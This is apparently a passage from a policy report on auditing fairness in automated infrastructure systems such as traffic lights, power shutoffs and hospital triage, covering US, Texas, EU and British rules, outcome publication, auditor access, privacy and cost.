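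In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 (M-25-21) covers federal agencies' own use of AI. For "high-impact" systems, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must test before use, assess the likely impact, monitor results and offer people a way to challenge decisions. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they granted a waiver. The rules apply to a veterans' hospital, but not to Boston's traffic lights, a private hospital or a Texas utility.

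Texas passed a general AI law in 2025 that bans using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone don't prove intent. If a utility used AI to choose which feeders to shut off, more frequent outages in Black neighbourhoods wouldn't be enough to prove a violation. The risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could help the utility look for such a disparity, but following it is voluntary.

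| Rule | Who must check | Against what | Who sees the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, roads and grids | Provider | The Act's duties, with thresholds the provider sets | National authorities | Correction, withdrawal or a fine |
| EU, emergency triage | Provider, and often the hospital | The same, plus likely harm to groups | National authorities, with basic details in the EU database | The same, and an explanation for the patient |
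| Britain, equality duty | Public authority | "Due regard" to equality | A court, if someone sues | The court can quash the decision |
| US memorandum | Federal agency | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | The agency, with a public list of uses | The agency must fix or stop the system |

In every row, the organisation that made the system or wants to use it does the first check. None of these rules sets a maximum wait, a limit on hours without power or an acceptable gap between districts.

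### Publishing outcomes by district

The simplest way to let outsiders check whether an automated system is fair is to publish how its decisions affected people. New York City law already requires something similar for hiring software. An independent auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer posts a summary. The law doesn't limit how much the selection rates can differ, but applicants can see the difference.

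A road authority could publish the average and longest waits at each crossing, and a utility could publish how many hours each feeder spent without power. A hospital could publish how many patients in each group got help leaving and how long they waited for it. EU countries could add these figures, and the rule each system follows, to the national registers that the Act already requires. Article 49 does not prevent a country from making its register public, although the Act's confidentiality rules would limit some of the details it could publish.

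District averages can hide a single terrible crossing or a household that loses power in every cut, so the tables should include the worst results too. They should also cover systems that aren't AI, since a fixed rule can be as unfair as a learned one.

### Access for outside auditors

Published tables can show a gap without explaining it. To find the cause, an auditor needs detailed records and the ability to test the system with different inputs. The EU already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, and a similar scheme could cover public infrastructure. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest starting with the right to run many queries and some protection against false answers.

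The Digital Omnibus now also lets users of high-risk AI systems, and providers and users of other AI, use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could therefore check whether its discharge forecast leads to ethnic minorities getting less help, even if the forecast isn't high-risk.

But the safeguards forbid the organisation from sharing the sensitive data with other parties, and require it to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An outside auditor would need another legal basis to see a hospital's data, and might arrive after the hospital had deleted it.

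One solution is to send the auditor's program to the data:

1. The auditor writes a program that compares delays between groups, and publishes it.
2. The hospital runs it on the original records, inside its own network.
3. Software removes any result based on too few people.
4. The auditor receives only the remaining totals.

This avoids much of the accuracy loss that Zaccour and colleagues found when auditors had to work with anonymised records. The auditor would still have to trust that the hospital used the right data. To check this, an official from the market surveillance authority could watch the run or compare a random sample of records with the originals.

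### Security, privacy and cost

Utilities have good reason to keep some information secret, since a map of every feeder that serves a hospital or water plant would help someone planning an attack. But the hours each neighbourhood spent without power are much less sensitive, because residents already know when their lights went out. A utility could publish those hours a month later and show the list of protected feeders only to the regulator and a vetted auditor. California's utilities already report shutoff times for each circuit, which makes secrecy about the whole system hard to justify.

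Privacy is a bigger concern in hospitals than on roads. A table that shows one Roma patient on a ward and a 15-hour delay may identify that person. The usual remedy is to hide figures for any group smaller than, say, ten. A ward with four Roma patients a month could publish quarterly, when the total reaches 12. Each figure would come later and be too uncertain to prove much by itself, but several years of figures could reveal a pattern. Traffic-light records raise little concern as long as they leave out messages from people's phones.

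The cost objection is strongest for small organisations. Storage is cheap. If each of 1,000 junctions records 20,000 events a day at 50 bytes each, the city collects 1 gigabyte a day, and a year of data fits on an ordinary hard drive at about 365 gigabytes. Staff time costs far more, because someone has to find broken detectors, explain missing data and answer questions about the results.

A national body could reduce this cost by writing one standard program for each kind of system, so that a small town or hospital wouldn't need its own data scientists. It could require simple outcome tables from every operator, and full audits only from those whose systems cut off power or ration emergency care, those with large unexplained gaps, and a few chosen at random.
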